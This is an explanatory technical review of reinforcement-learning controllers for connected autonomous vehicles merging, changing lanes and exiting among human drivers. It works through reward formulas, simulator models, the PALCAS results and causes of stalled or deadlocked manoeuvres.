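# Safety and Reliability of Reinforcement-Learning Controllers for Connected Autonomous Vehicles in Mixed Traffic

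## How a learned controller drives among human drivers

A connected autonomous vehicle (CAV) drives itself and exchanges data with other vehicles or roadside equipment. Many research groups train CAV controllers by reinforcement learning (RL), in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results and gradually learns which actions earn the most reward. The training takes place mostly in simulated traffic. Much of it covers joining a highway from a ramp, changing lanes and leaving at the right exit, and it places the CAV among human drivers because CAVs and human-driven cars will have to share lanes for a long time.

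### What the car knows, and who surrounds it

A CAV can have vehicle-to-vehicle, vehicle-to-infrastructure and vehicle-to-cloud data links (Hua, Qi and colleagues, 2023, *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles Control*). *Ramp Metering Control via Hybrid State Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes only that connected cars transmit their positions and speeds. Other designs assume more. *PALCAS* (Ibork, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a lane-change system in which a roadside unit (a radio station with a computer) manages each 0.8 km stretch of highway. The unit has the speed and lane of every car near the one it is steering, and also each car's distance from its exit, which a camera could not measure. The units also send one another traffic densities, so that a car can react to a jam it cannot yet detect.

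In mixed traffic, automated and human-driven vehicles use the same lanes, and the penetration rate is the share of vehicles that are CAVs. Ibork and colleagues vary this rate from 5% to 60%, while *Self-Interest and Systemic Benefits* (2025) uses 25%, 50% and 75%. At 5%, about 19 in 20 of the vehicles around a CAV have human drivers, and it can count on almost none of its neighbours to cooperate. At 60%, the car in the next lane probably runs the same controller.

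Merging and exiting are harder than cruising because the car has a limited stretch of road in which to act and depends on other drivers to leave a gap. A car travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h) on a 100 m acceleration lane has four seconds to find a gap, and a car that passes its off-ramp cannot go back. *A Review on Reinforcement Learning-based Highway Autonomous Vehicle Control* points out that drivers differ in style, and that even the same driver may react differently to the same situation. A car that waits for a large gap slows the traffic behind it, while one that forces its way into a small gap risks a collision or a hard stop. Human drivers find this difficult too. Ibork and colleagues cite US government figures of 556,309 vehicles in merging and lane-change crashes in 2023, with 838 deaths.

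### Reinforcement learning on one example

A car might be in lane 3 of a five-lane highway, counting from the right, with its exit 1 km ahead from lane 1. At 30 m/s, it has about 33 seconds to make two lane changes.

The *state* is the list of numbers that describes the situation at one moment. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (Yan, Cui and colleagues, 2026) uses 29 numbers: the position, speed in two directions and heading of the car and four neighbours, plus the car's lane, target lane, desired speed and a flag for being near a lane boundary. These values come straight from the simulator, so the distances have no measurement error. For the example car, the list also needs the distance to the exit, because without it the controller could not distinguish an exit 1 km away from one 100 m away.

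An *action* is what the car does next. Yan and colleagues let their controller choose among five discrete actions: speed up, slow down, hold speed, move one lane left, or move one lane right. A continuous action is a number, such as an acceleration or a steering angle. Ibork and colleagues combine the two kinds, so their controller can change lanes, hold its speed, or choose any acceleration between −4.5 and 2.6 m/s².

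After each action the simulator returns a *reward*, usually a weighted sum of terms for speed, safety, comfort and progress along the route. The route term in PALCAS is a penalty based on the time left before the exit and the time needed for the remaining lane changes, which is two seconds each when the road is clear. The example car has 33 seconds left and needs four seconds for its two lane changes, so the penalty is almost zero. If the traffic in lane 2 leaves no safe gap, the formula divides the four seconds by a feasibility factor between 0 and 1. At a factor of 0.1 the car needs 40 seconds, more than it has, and the penalty rises almost to its maximum.

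A *policy*, written π(a|s), is the rule that gives the probability of each action a in each state s. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected *discounted return*:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t r_t\Big]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step t, and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that come later. Ibork and colleagues set γ to 0.995 and use simulation steps of 0.1 s. If the car decides at every step, a reward for reaching an exit in 33 seconds counts for about 19% of its full value. With γ at 0.99 it would count for less than 4%, and the reward for a little extra speed now could easily outweigh the reward for reaching the exit.

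An *episode* is one run from a starting state to an end. For the example car, an episode ends when the car takes the exit, drives past it or crashes. Training consists of thousands of episodes.

### Two ways to learn

Deep Q-learning is a value-based method that learns what each action is worth and derives its policy from those values. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the expected return after taking action a in state s and driving well afterwards. A neural network estimates it, and the car usually takes the action with the highest estimate but occasionally picks one at random to explore. Suppose the example car moves right at 600 m from the exit, receives reward r and arrives in state s′. The program then computes a target, $y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$, and adjusts the network so that its estimate for "lane right" moves towards y. Over many such updates, the effect of missing an exit spreads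 back to the estimates for earlier moments, when the car could still have changed lanes. Yan and colleagues describe two ways to keep training stable. A replay buffer stores past steps and returns them in random order, so that the network does not learn from a run of nearly identical moments. A second copy of the network, which changes more slowly, supplies the Q-values in the target, so that each update to the estimate does not immediately shift its own target. Finding the maximum is simple with five actions but difficult with infinitely many possible accelerations, so PALCAS adds another network that proposes an acceleration for the first one to score.

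Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a policy-based method and adjusts the action probabilities directly. The car drives a batch of episodes with its current policy. A second network, the critic, learns what return to expect from each state, and the difference between the return that followed an action and the critic's expectation is that action's *advantage*, A. Training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less so. The danger is too large a step, because the batch only holds evidence about driving roughly as the car drove when it collected the data. PPO therefore takes the ratio ρ of an action's new probability to its old one and maximises

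$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A)\big]$$

with ε commonly at 0.2. If the example car chose "lane right" with probability 0.30 and it turned out well, the update gains nothing from raising that probability beyond 0.36. The program then throws the batch away and drives a new one. PPO handles continuous actions without extra machinery, since the policy network can just as well output the mean and spread of an acceleration.

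### Many cars learning at once

So far the example car has been the only learner. When several CAVs train together, each car's environment keeps changing as the others learn. Early in training, a CAV in lane 2 may never yield, so the example car learns to brake and merge behind it. Later the lane-2 car learns to open a gap, and the example car no longer needs to brake. Hua and colleagues identify this changing environment and each car's limited view as the main problems with letting every car learn independently.

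One common remedy is parameter sharing, in which all cars run the same network and every car's experience trains it. *Meta-Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Fast Adaptation of Interactive Policies* (2026) does this and feeds the network an index number for each vehicle, so two cars can still act differently in the same situation. According to the paper, a shared network may rule out some better joint behaviour, though the simulations showed no sign of this. Another remedy gives the critic more information than the cars have. *Stability-Preserving Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneity-Aware Composite Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control* (2026) describes this method for traffic lights, where the critic gets a summary of the whole road network during training and each junction afterwards acts on its own local view. The same method works for cars because only the policy has to run on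 the road.

A CAV normally has only a limited view of the traffic around it, which is called partial observation. In *CARGO*, the ramp-merging study by Teng, Li and Huang (2026), each car sees at most its four nearest neighbours within 150 m, and the human drivers do not learn. In PALCAS, the learner is instead the roadside unit, which issues actions for all the CAVs on its stretch of road. The units share what they learn by sending their network weights to a central server, which averages them.

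### The simulated highway

Two free simulators are common in this literature. Highway-env is small and fast. Teng and colleagues use a modified version with a 520 m main road, a 100 m merging section and between four and ten vehicles, half of them CAVs. SUMO (Simulation of Urban Mobility), whose lane-change model comes from the German Aerospace Center, simulates each vehicle individually across whole road networks. Ibork and colleagues used SUMO to build a 2.4 km, five-lane highway with several ramps and 3,200 vehicles per hour in each main lane.

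Formulas play the human drivers in both. A car-following model sets the speed, and the best known is the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) of Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing, in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*:

$$\dot v = a\left[1 - \left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^{4} - \left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^{2}\right], \qquad s^* = s_0 + vT + \frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}$$

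The first two terms make the driver accelerate, at most at rate a, and ease off near the desired speed $v_0$. The last term brakes when the actual gap s falls short of the desired gap s\*. The desired gap is the sum of a standing distance $s_0$, the distance covered in a following time T, and an extra amount that grows with the closing speed Δv, where b is a comfortable rate of braking. With $s_0$ at 2 m and T at 1.5 s, a driver at 30 m/s behind an equally fast car aims for 47 m. If someone cuts in at half that distance, the braking term quadruples at once. Treiber and colleagues show that this braking keeps the model free of collisions. This holds for cars following one another in a single lane, but a car that swerves in too late can still cause a collision. SUMO uses a modified Krauss model by default. Its sigma setting runs from 0 for perfect drivers to 1 for very erratic ones, according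 to *Traffic Intersection Simulation Using Turning Movement Count Data in SUMO* (2025). Teng and colleagues vary their IDM drivers by adding 5% random noise to acceleration and steering.

Teng and colleagues use a second model, MOBIL ("minimizing overall braking induced by lane changes"), to decide when drivers change lanes. It allows a change only if the new follower would not have to brake harder than a safe limit, typically 4 m/s², and the driver's own gain in acceleration exceeds a small threshold plus the loss to the drivers behind multiplied by a politeness factor p. With p at zero, the driver's gain is not weighed against the loss to others, and *Modeling lane-changing decisions with MOBIL* presents raising p as the way to make driving more cooperative. The basic rule has no term for a destination, so a driver following MOBIL alone would not change lanes in order to reach an exit.

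SUMO's lane-change model, described in Erdmann's *Lane-Changing Model in SUMO*, gives simulated drivers four motives: following the route, helping others, gaining speed and keeping right. A route-driven change to the right becomes urgent when the remaining distance, less an allowance for traffic, is shorter than speed × number of lanes to cross × 20 seconds. A simulated human in the example car's place would need 30 × 2 × 20 = 1,200 m, so the change is already urgent at 1 km, even on an empty road. From then on the driver slows down if necessary and gets blocking cars to make room. Lane changes are instantaneous by default, so *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025) switches to an alternative model with gradual ones, as do Ibork and colleagues.

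The learned controller steers its cars in SUMO through an interface called TraCI, and the experimenter chooses how SUMO handles the lane changes it requests. According to Erdmann, one setting executes a requested lane change regardless of other drivers, another prevents only immediate collisions, and others enforce safe distances. The same policy can crash often under the first setting and hardly ever under those that enforce safe distances, so a collision figure from SUMO means little unless the paper states the setting. According to Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, IDM and MOBIL, the models that simulate the human drivers, capture aggregate traffic better than the variety of individual drivers.

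### Four qualities under test

| Quality | Question | A measure in use |
|---|---|---|
| Task completion | Did the car do what its route required? | Share of CAVs that leave at their exit (Ibork and colleagues) |
| Collisions | Did anyone crash? | Share of episodes with any crash (Teng and colleagues) |
| Comfort | Was the ride smooth? | Acceleration within 1.47 m/s² (Ibork and colleagues) |
| Robustness | Does performance hold when conditions change? | Results across traffic densities (Teng and colleagues) |

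Papers may use the same term for different measures. Ibork and colleagues define the collision rate as the share of CAVs that crash, whereas Teng and colleagues count episodes with a collision. If one of five CAVs hits a human-driven car, the collision rate for that run is 20% under the first definition, and the run counts as one failed episode under the second.

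## Task completion and missed highway exits

The task completion rate is the share of vehicles that do what their routes require, which on a highway usually means merging from a ramp, taking the right exit, or reaching a particular lane before the road divides. Researchers need to measure it separately from collisions because a car can avoid every collision by never attempting the manoeuvre. Yan and colleagues tested six controllers on a highway-exit task, with 1,000 simulated episodes each. One controller switched to the Intelligent Driver Model, a car-following formula, whenever the learned action was unsafe. It avoided collisions in 97.8% of episodes but took the exit in only 0.1%, probably because the formula doesn't include lane changes. The controller that Yan and colleagues propose took the exit in 80.2% of episodes and never crashed. The other four took the exit in between 0% and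 50.2% of episodes.

Controllers can also complete the task while colliding more often. In the intersection tests of *SIGN-MAPPO* (2026), every car got through under nine traffic conditions, and collision rates stayed below 0.36%. A tenth test combined heavy traffic with mostly aggressive drivers who braked, accelerated or changed lanes without warning. Traffic still cleared the junction, but the collision rate was 8.42%, compared with 0.10% in the earlier heavy-traffic test.

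### What counts as completing the task

Ibork and colleagues, whose PALCAS system steers CAVs from roadside units, use two rates. The *destination success rate* (DSR) is the share of CAVs that leave the highway to continue their routes. The *merging success rate* (MSR) is the share of merging CAVs that enter the main road without colliding and without stopping at the end of the acceleration lane.

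Yan and colleagues also report a merging success rate, but an episode can count as a success even if it includes a crash. The controller that falls back on the car-following formula merged successfully in 89.3% of episodes, and only 48.2% of its episodes were collision-free, so at least 41% included both a successful merge and a crash. Merging rates are hard to interpret unless the paper explains how it treats collisions.

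A car can also take the wrong exit or the wrong branch of a junction. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained city-driving policies by self-play, in which copies of one policy drive all the cars. On standard test routes in the CARLA simulator, the cars left their route in 45% of scenarios and got blocked in 17%. Cars often left the route when stopped vehicles were in the way. One car began its right turn towards the next waypoint, then swung back onto the main road.

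PALCAS aborts a lane change if the CAV does not complete it within two seconds. The car may well succeed on the next try, so an aborted change is not yet a failed task. None of the five measures that Ibork and colleagues report counts aborted changes. Frequent aborted changes would still matter to drivers in the next lane.

*Driving in Dense Traffic with Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2019) tests whether a car can change lanes before a dead end within 40 seconds, with traffic in the target lane throughout. The car succeeds if it changes lanes in time and stays in the new lane for at least five seconds. It fails if it hits another vehicle, runs out of road, leaves the roadway or runs out of time. A 10% failure rate could therefore mean that one car in ten crashed or that one in ten stopped safely at the dead end. The paper also calculates the time to merge and the smallest distance to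 other vehicles from successful episodes only, so a controller that succeeds only in easy traffic can look quicker and safer on those averages than one that also succeeds in hard traffic.

### Driving safely past the exit

Suppose a car is in lane 2 with 150 m left before its exit ramp, and lane 1 is full. No gap opens, so the car drives on at normal speed and turns round at the next exit. The trip counts as a failure in the DSR but does not raise the collision rate.

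At 150 m, the car should drive on past the exit. Pushing into a gap that is too short, or stopping in a live lane to wait, would endanger other people to save a detour of a few minutes. *Non-local Evasive Overtaking of Downstream Incidents in Distributed Behavior Planning* (Kreidieh, Farid and Oguchi, 2022) builds this into its simulation, which counts a car as a failure if it is not in the exit lane 10 m before the ramp and sends it on along the main highway.

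But the traffic beside the car at 150 m depends partly on what the car did over the previous kilometre. Hoel, Driggs-Campbell and colleagues (2019), in *Combining Planning and Deep Reinforcement Learning in Tactical Decision Making*, tested this with a simulated 12 m truck. It starts in the leftmost of four lanes, 1 km before an exit on the right, with around 20 cars on the road. The program removes every action that would lead to a collision, so each failed episode is a safe drive past the exit. They compared four ways of driving on 100 test episodes:

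| How the truck decides | Reached the exit |
|---|---|
| Change right as soon as it is safe | 54% |
| Search: simulate 2,000 possible futures before each decision | 70% |
| Learned policy alone | 14% |
| Search guided by the learned policy | 100% |

The exit was therefore within reach in all 46 episodes in which the simple rule missed it. Hoel and colleagues show one such situation, with the truck in the leftmost lane 300 m from the exit and six vehicles in the other lanes, all at 21 m/s. The truck can reach the exit only by slowing down, falling in behind the others and then moving right. The simple rule accelerated and got stuck beside them. The unguided search never found the solution and stayed in its lane, since lane changes carried a small penalty. The 14% is a little unfair to the learned policy, which Hoel and colleagues trained to guide a search, not to drive alone.

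A safe miss is the controller's failure if some safe course of action earlier on would have reached the exit, and bad luck if none would. The DSR does not distinguish between the two. A tester can separate them by replaying the same starting traffic with a stronger planner, as Hoel and colleagues in effect did. Their planner predicted the other vehicles' movements with the same formulas that moved them in the simulation, an advantage it would lack on a real road. Some of those 46 exits might therefore have been out of reach among real drivers.

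### PALCAS and its comparisons

Ibork and colleagues divided their 2.4 km, five-lane highway into three stretches, each with one on-ramp, one off-ramp and one roadside unit. Each ramp lane fed in 600 vehicles per hour. The simulator removed vehicles that crashed.

They compared PALCAS with two other controllers. In the *centralised* controller, a single program observes the entire highway and steers every CAV on it. In the *isolated* controller, each roadside unit learns only from its own stretch, and the units do not average their networks as they do in PALCAS. The fourth column below shows PALCAS without the priority reward, the part of the reward that moves cars towards their exits.

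| Measure | CAV share | PALCAS | Centralised | Isolated | PALCAS without priority reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left at their exit (DSR, %) | 5% | 83.2 | 80.3 | 79.9 | 79.2 |
| | 10% | 84.0 | 78.1 | 77.3 | 81.2 |
| | 20% | 89.1 | 76.7 | 76.3 | 77.4 |
| | 40% | 90.2 | 62.2 | 58.9 | 69.1 |
| | 60% | 94.0 | 40.3 | 43.9 | 60.3 |
| Merged (MSR, %) | 5% | 87.2 | 87.8 | 87.2 | 80.9 |
| | 10% | 87.4 | 87.0 | 85.5 | 77.4 |
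| | 20% | 89.8 | 89.0 | 89.8 | 70.3 |
| | 40% | 92.3 | 92.8 | 91.8 | 59.0 |
| | 60% | 93.3 | 94.0 | 94.3 | 49.5 |
| CAVs that crashed (%) | 5% | 5.6 | 4.8 | 8.0 | 36.0 |
| | 10% | 5.7 | 3.2 | 8.3 | 35.2 |
| | 20% | 5.0 | 4.7 | 7.5 | 34.8 |
| | 40% | 3.7 | 3.0 | 8.1 | 27.8 |
| | 60% | 2.5 | 3.1 | 10.0 | 26.3 |

At a 5% penetration rate, PALCAS leads in the share of CAVs that reach their exits by about three percentage points, less than the spread of roughly five points that the paper gives for each figure. At 60%, 94% of its CAVs reach their exits, against 40% and 44% for the other two controllers. Crashes explain little of the difference, since only 3.1% of the centralised controller's CAVs crashed. The recorded lane positions show that the main cause is that cars under the centralised and isolated controllers stay in the fast lane too long. A PALCAS car with a distant exit starts in the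 leftmost lane, drifts right and is in the exit lane about 400 m before the ramp.

This does not show up in the merging results. At 60%, the three controllers have merging rates of 93.3%, 94.0% and 94.3%, and the differences are far smaller than the spread. Merging takes one lane change within a single roadside unit's stretch, so a controller can learn it without looking far ahead. A car with a distant exit has to make up to four lane changes, and the effect of starting too late appears only at the ramp.

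Average speed would also have been misleading. At 60%, traffic averaged 29.1 m/s under the centralised controller and 30.0 m/s under PALCAS, even though most of the centralised controller's CAVs missed their exits.

The results in every column probably look better than they otherwise would because the simulator removes wrecks before they can block an exit lane, and because all the results come from one road. The comparison is also narrow, since Ibork and colleagues built both rival controllers themselves. They did not include a simple rule such as "change right as soon as it is safe", or report how many of the simulated human drivers reached their exits.

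### The urgency calculation

The priority reward has two parts, an urgency term and a staging penalty. The urgency term sets the time left against the time needed, as in the earlier example of the car in lane 3. For a car at distance d from its exit, driving at speed v with n lanes still to cross,

$$\tau_{\text{left}} = \frac{d}{v}, \qquad \tau_{\text{need}} = \frac{n\,\tau_0}{p}, \qquad u = -\frac{1}{1+e^{\,\tau_{\text{left}}-\tau_{\text{need}}}}$$

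Here $\tau_0$ is the two seconds that one lane change takes on a clear road, and p is the feasibility factor. If the car has plenty of time, the exponential is large and u is close to 0. As the car runs short of time, the exponential approaches 0 and u approaches −1. When the two times are equal, u is −0.5. Most of the change happens within a few seconds either side of that point, with u at −0.12 when the car has two seconds to spare and −0.88 when it is two seconds short.

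A weight w then scales the urgency by how close the exit is and how many lanes remain:

$$w = 2\left(1-\sigma\!\left(\tfrac{d}{1000}\right)\right)\cdot\frac{n}{L-1}$$

L is the number of lanes, and σ is the logistic function, $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

A car travelling at 30 m/s, 400 m from its exit and three lanes away, has 400/30 = 13.3 seconds before it reaches the exit. Its three lane changes would take six seconds on a clear road, and the feasibility factor increases that time. The weight is 0.80 × 3/4 = 0.60 regardless of traffic.

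| | Easy traffic (p = 0.9) | Dense traffic (p = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Time left | 13.3 s | 13.3 s |
| Time needed | 6 / 0.9 = 6.7 s | 6 / 0.2 = 30 s |
| Urgency u | −0.001 | −1.000 |
| Urgency × weight | −0.001 | −0.60 |

The same car in the same place gets almost no penalty in easy traffic and nearly the maximum penalty in dense traffic. The two times are equal at a feasibility of 0.45.

The staging penalty works in the other direction and keeps cars out of the exit lane while their exit is still far off:

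$$p_{\text{stage}} = -2\left(\sigma\!\left(\tfrac{d}{1000}\right)-0.5\right)\left(1-\frac{n}{L-1}\right)$$

It is only −0.05 for the example car, but it would be −0.76 for a car already in the exit lane with 2 km to go. Together, the two parts reward a car for using the left lanes early and moving right in time.

The feasibility factor depends on the projected *time-to-collision*, the number of seconds until two vehicles would touch if both kept their present speed and course. PALCAS calculates this time for the vehicles ahead and behind as if the car were already in the target lane, then uses the smaller value. The factor is 0.5 at 1.5 seconds and rises steeply above that. With the paper's example steepness, feasibility is 0.9 at 1.72 seconds and 0.2 at 1.36 seconds, so about a third of a second separates the "easy" column from the "dense" one. The factor uses the gap in one target lane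 for all three lane changes, although the gaps in the lanes beyond may be quite different.

If all the cars drive at the same speed, time-to-collision is infinite because none is closing on another, and the factor is 1 even when the gap is barely longer than the car. A separate safety term in the reward, which uses minimum distances, has to cover that case.

Slowing down also reduces the penalty, because it increases the time left. At 10 m/s the example car has 40 seconds, and its urgency almost disappears even in dense traffic. Slowing down is sometimes the right choice, as it was for the truck in the tests by Hoel and colleagues. Close to the ramp, however, a crawling car would get almost no penalty for staying in the wrong lane. Ibork and colleagues therefore switch formulas when a car is within 50 m of its exit and slower than 5 m/s. Its urgency is then −p, so it gets a penalty for staying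 put when a safe gap is open beside it.

### What the priority reward contributed

At a 60% penetration rate, removing the priority reward from PALCAS lowered the share of CAVs that reached their exits from 94.0% to 60.3%. Merging success fell from 93.3% to 49.5%, and the collision rate rose from 2.5% to 26.3%.

Ibork and colleagues conclude that the priority reward is essential for coordinating the cars, but they do not explain why a term about exits should matter so much for merging. The staging penalty may be the reason. Ramp cars join the rightmost lane, which is also the exit lane, and the penalty clears that lane of cars that do not need it yet. Without it, the lane would be fuller when ramp cars merge. Removing the priority reward also removed the feasibility factor, which gives a car near its exit a smaller penalty when it is next to a safe gap, and this may account for some of the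 collisions.

The isolated controller in the table is, by the paper's description, PALCAS without sharing between roadside units, so it still has the priority reward. At 60% it got only 43.9% of CAVs to their exits, fewer than the version that shared but had no priority reward. Sharing therefore mattered at least as much as the priority reward for exits, while the priority reward mattered far more for merging and collisions. One likely reason sharing helps with exits is that an isolated unit can pass a car on in the fast lane and never learn from the result, because the car misses its exit in the next unit's stretch.

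### Why more CAVs made the other controllers worse

As the penetration rate rises, PALCAS improves, while the exit rates of the centralised and isolated controllers roughly halve. Ibork and colleagues attribute these declines to the centralised controller's limited ability to coordinate many cars and the isolated controller's lack of shared knowledge.

The centralised controller's reward is a sum over all CAVs. If the whole inflow fits on the road, the highway holds nearly 400 vehicles at a time, of which about 20 are CAVs at a 5% penetration rate and about 220 at 60%. One missed exit changes the sum noticeably when there are 20 CAVs, but it is almost lost among the other rewards when there are 220. This makes it hard for training to link the missed exit to the decision that caused it.

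A second cause probably affects both controllers. At 5% CAV penetration, a CAV that stays left too long is surrounded mostly by simulated human drivers, who move over well before their own exits and help others change lanes. At 60%, most of the cars in the fast lane are CAVs that also stay left too long, so they all need to cross in the same last few hundred metres and get in one another's way.

Kreidieh and colleagues saw similar crowding in a simpler test without an exit, where a slow or stopped vehicle blocked one lane. Their CAVs received advance warning and moved out of that lane early. At high penetration rates, CAVs that followed only this warning crowded into the neighbouring lane, and the benefit shrank. Adding MOBIL's politeness term restored the benefit.

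### Lane changes with a deadline, before and since

Kreidieh and colleagues tested whether connected cars change lanes better when they have advance information about the cause of a jam. They used a rule rather than a learned policy. In their second test, the cars had to reach an off-ramp 1.9 km along the highway while a slow vehicle, moving at 5 m/s with a queue behind it, blocked the lane they needed. The exit was the destination of 20% of vehicles. Connected cars received the positions of the head and tail of the queue and the average speeds near it.

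The rule first estimates where the car would draw level with the head of the queue if it tried to overtake. Suppose the head is 300 m in front, the queue moves at 5 m/s and the next lane at 20 m/s. The car gains 15 m every second, so it draws level after 20 seconds, 400 m further on. If a safe return to the exit lane takes another 150 m, the car needs 550 m to overtake. With the ramp 500 m away, it joins the queue under this rule. If the ramp were 800 m away, it would overtake.

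The connected cars reached the ramp far more often than the simulated human drivers, who changed lanes without taking the slow vehicle into account. Average speed fell slightly. Errors in the reported queue position, with a standard deviation of up to 250 m, made little difference. Kreidieh and colleagues left the politeness term out of this test because it makes a car less likely to make the lane changes its route requires.

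Yan and colleagues reward a learned controller in stages. Apart from a 320-point penalty for a crash, half of the reward is for speed within the safe-distance rules, a quarter is for entering the lane next to the ramp, and a quarter is for entering the ramp lane itself. The staged rewards let the controller learn before it has ever reached an exit. In ordinary traffic, the car missed its exit without crashing in about one in five episodes, even though its speed was limited to 10 m/s, which is slow for a highway. When some of the surrounding cars made forced lane changes, it still took the exit in 81.5% of episodes, but 7.3% of episodes now included a collision.

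City driving has the same kind of deadline, because a car must be in the turning lane before the junction. *Joint longitudinal-lateral trajectory planning for CAVs in mixed traffic at signalized intersections* (Liu et al., 2026) combines a learned policy with a supervisory module. The module uses models of human drivers to simulate the manoeuvre, checks whether it is feasible and safe, and then chooses between the learned policy and a rule-based one. It predicts further ahead than the feasibility factor in PALCAS, which uses only current speeds and gaps. In experiments with traffic data from Langfang, China, the combination outperformed conventional methods and other multi-car learning methods.

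Sisask and colleagues tested their self-play policy in 128 scenarios where the car had to turn but started in the wrong lane. It turned from the wrong lane only once. Before right turns it usually changed lanes almost immediately, but before left turns it waited until one to three seconds before the turn, which is 14 to 42 m at 50 km/h. Such late changes usually work among copies of the policy, but Sisask and colleagues list heavy reliance on other vehicles' cooperation as one of its likely weaknesses. If a human driver in the next lane did not give way in those last seconds, the car would still be in the wrong lane at the junction.

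## Stalled lane changes and cars that block each other

A car that needs to change lanes when the next lane is full has to wait, and often it should. If ten cars are passing and the road behind them is empty, waiting a few seconds for a gap is the safe choice. In a *stalled lane change*, the car waits, hesitates or stops without completing the move, even though a safe gap was available or nothing will change while it waits. In a *deadlock*, two or more vehicles each wait for another and none moves. A *blocked* vehicle has stopped and does not start again, whatever the cause. This includes a car in a deadlock and a car that stops by itself halfway round a corner.

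These cases are hard to separate in a simulator's log. *CRRL* (Fatima, Ellefsen and Moonen, 2026) classifies a car as stalled when it stays below 0.5 km/h for more than 50 consecutive simulation steps. That rule would also catch a car waiting properly for cross traffic, and would miss a car that cruises at 25 m/s beside the lane it needs until it has passed its exit. The replay with a stronger planner, used to separate avoidable missed exits from unlucky ones, would work here too.

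### Why a stalled car looks safe in the results

A car that never attempts its manoeuvre does well on comfort as well as on collisions, because its acceleration and jerk are both zero while it stands still. Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, and passengers feel it as a jolt.

Stopping on a ramp is dangerous because the car then needs a larger gap to merge. Suppose the main lane moves at 25 m/s and a car has stopped at the end of the acceleration lane. At 2.6 m/s², the strongest acceleration in the PALCAS tests, it needs 9.6 seconds and 120 m to reach the speed of the traffic, while a car in the main lane covers 240 m. Unless the driver behind brakes, the stopped car needs a gap of at least 120 m, or almost five seconds, plus a safety margin. In a lane that carries 1,500 vehicles an hour, a car passes every 2.4 seconds on average. A car joining at 25 m/s would need only an ordinary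 following distance in front and behind.

Other people bear part of this risk. If a main-lane driver brakes hard for the slow car and is rear-ended, a collision rate that counts only crashed CAVs stays at zero.

### When waiting pays better than trying

Training can teach a car to stall. In *Cooperation-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Merging in Dense Traffic* (2019), Bouton, Nakhaei and colleagues trained a merging policy in traffic moving at about 5 m/s, with some gaps shorter than 2 m. The policy received +1 for reaching a point 50 m past the merge and −1 for a collision. There was no direct penalty for waiting, although a discount factor of 0.95 per step reduced the reward for arriving late. When trained in dense traffic from the start, the policy learned to stay still in the merge lane, which avoided collisions but never completed the merge.

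Standing still is worth 0. Suppose an attempt to move either reaches the goal after 20 steps, which is worth 0.95²⁰ = 0.36 at the start, or ends in a crash after 5 steps, which is worth −0.95⁵ = −0.77. Trying is then better than waiting only if it succeeds more than 68% of the time. An untrained car in dense traffic succeeds far less often, so it learns early on to stand still. Once it has stopped moving, it rarely meets the drivers who would have made room.

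Bouton and colleagues solved this by starting training in lighter traffic, with 5 to 12 cars on a 150 m lane. They considered rewarding every step forward, but judged that this would need too much tuning. In PALCAS, Ibork and colleagues instead added a "deadlock penalty" to the reward to encourage ramp cars to merge early. *Reinforcement Learning with Iterative Reasoning for Merging in Dense Traffic* (2020) also reports that standard training fails to produce a good strategy, and uses a staged method in which each new agent trains among drivers from the earlier, less sophisticated stages.

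Even a policy that does try can get nowhere if a safety shield, a module that vetoes unsafe actions, forbids every attempt.

### The freezing robot problem

A car may also stall because it expects nobody to yield. Roboticists encountered this problem first, with robots moving among pedestrians. *Unfreezing the Robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) calls it the "freezing robot" problem. Once the surroundings become complex enough, the planner classifies every path forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes unnecessary detours.

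*Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) argues that predicting each pedestrian's movement more precisely helps prevent stalls only in sparse crowds. Several research groups worked on such predictions because small errors grow with time. If a robot knows a pedestrian's speed only to within 0.5 m/s, it knows their position four seconds later only to within 2 m, and in a crowd these areas of uncertainty overlap and leave no clear path. But even if the robot knew exactly where everyone was about to walk, a row of people walking shoulder to shoulder would leave it no way through, and it would have to go round them. In one run in a Caltech dining hall, the robot hit a wall while trying to get out of people's way, although the people there were passing between one another.

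People can move through crowds because they adjust to each other. Trautman calls this joint collision avoidance. His model predicts all the paths together, including the robot's, so that each bends around the others. He tested it in 488 runs in the dining hall. A planner that ignored cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the best version of the cooperative model, which performed about as well as humans steering the robot remotely. The crowd density for that comparison was nearly 1 person per square metre according to the thesis, but nearly 0.8 according to *Robot navigation in dense human crowds* (2015), the journal article on the same runs.

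The argument applies almost unchanged to cars. A 4 m car cannot enter a 2 m gap, however well it predicts the traffic, so someone has to lengthen the gap. *Driving in Dense Traffic with Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* draws this conclusion and lets the policy learn the interaction by trial and error, without an explicit model of the other drivers. Bouton and colleagues do model the other drivers explicitly, giving each simulated driver a cooperation level c between 0 and 1. A driver yields if the merging car's predicted time to the merge point is less than c times the driver's own. If the driver is six seconds away and the merging car is four seconds away, a driver with c = 0.8 yields because 4 is less than 4.8, while a driver with c = 0.5 does not because 4 is more than 3.

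The merging car cannot observe c directly. It predicts each neighbour's next movement twice, once assuming the driver yields and once assuming the driver does not, and updates its estimate of c according to which prediction fits better. With these estimates, the policy did better than standard RL and had fewer deadlocks than a planner that simulated the traffic ahead while driving.

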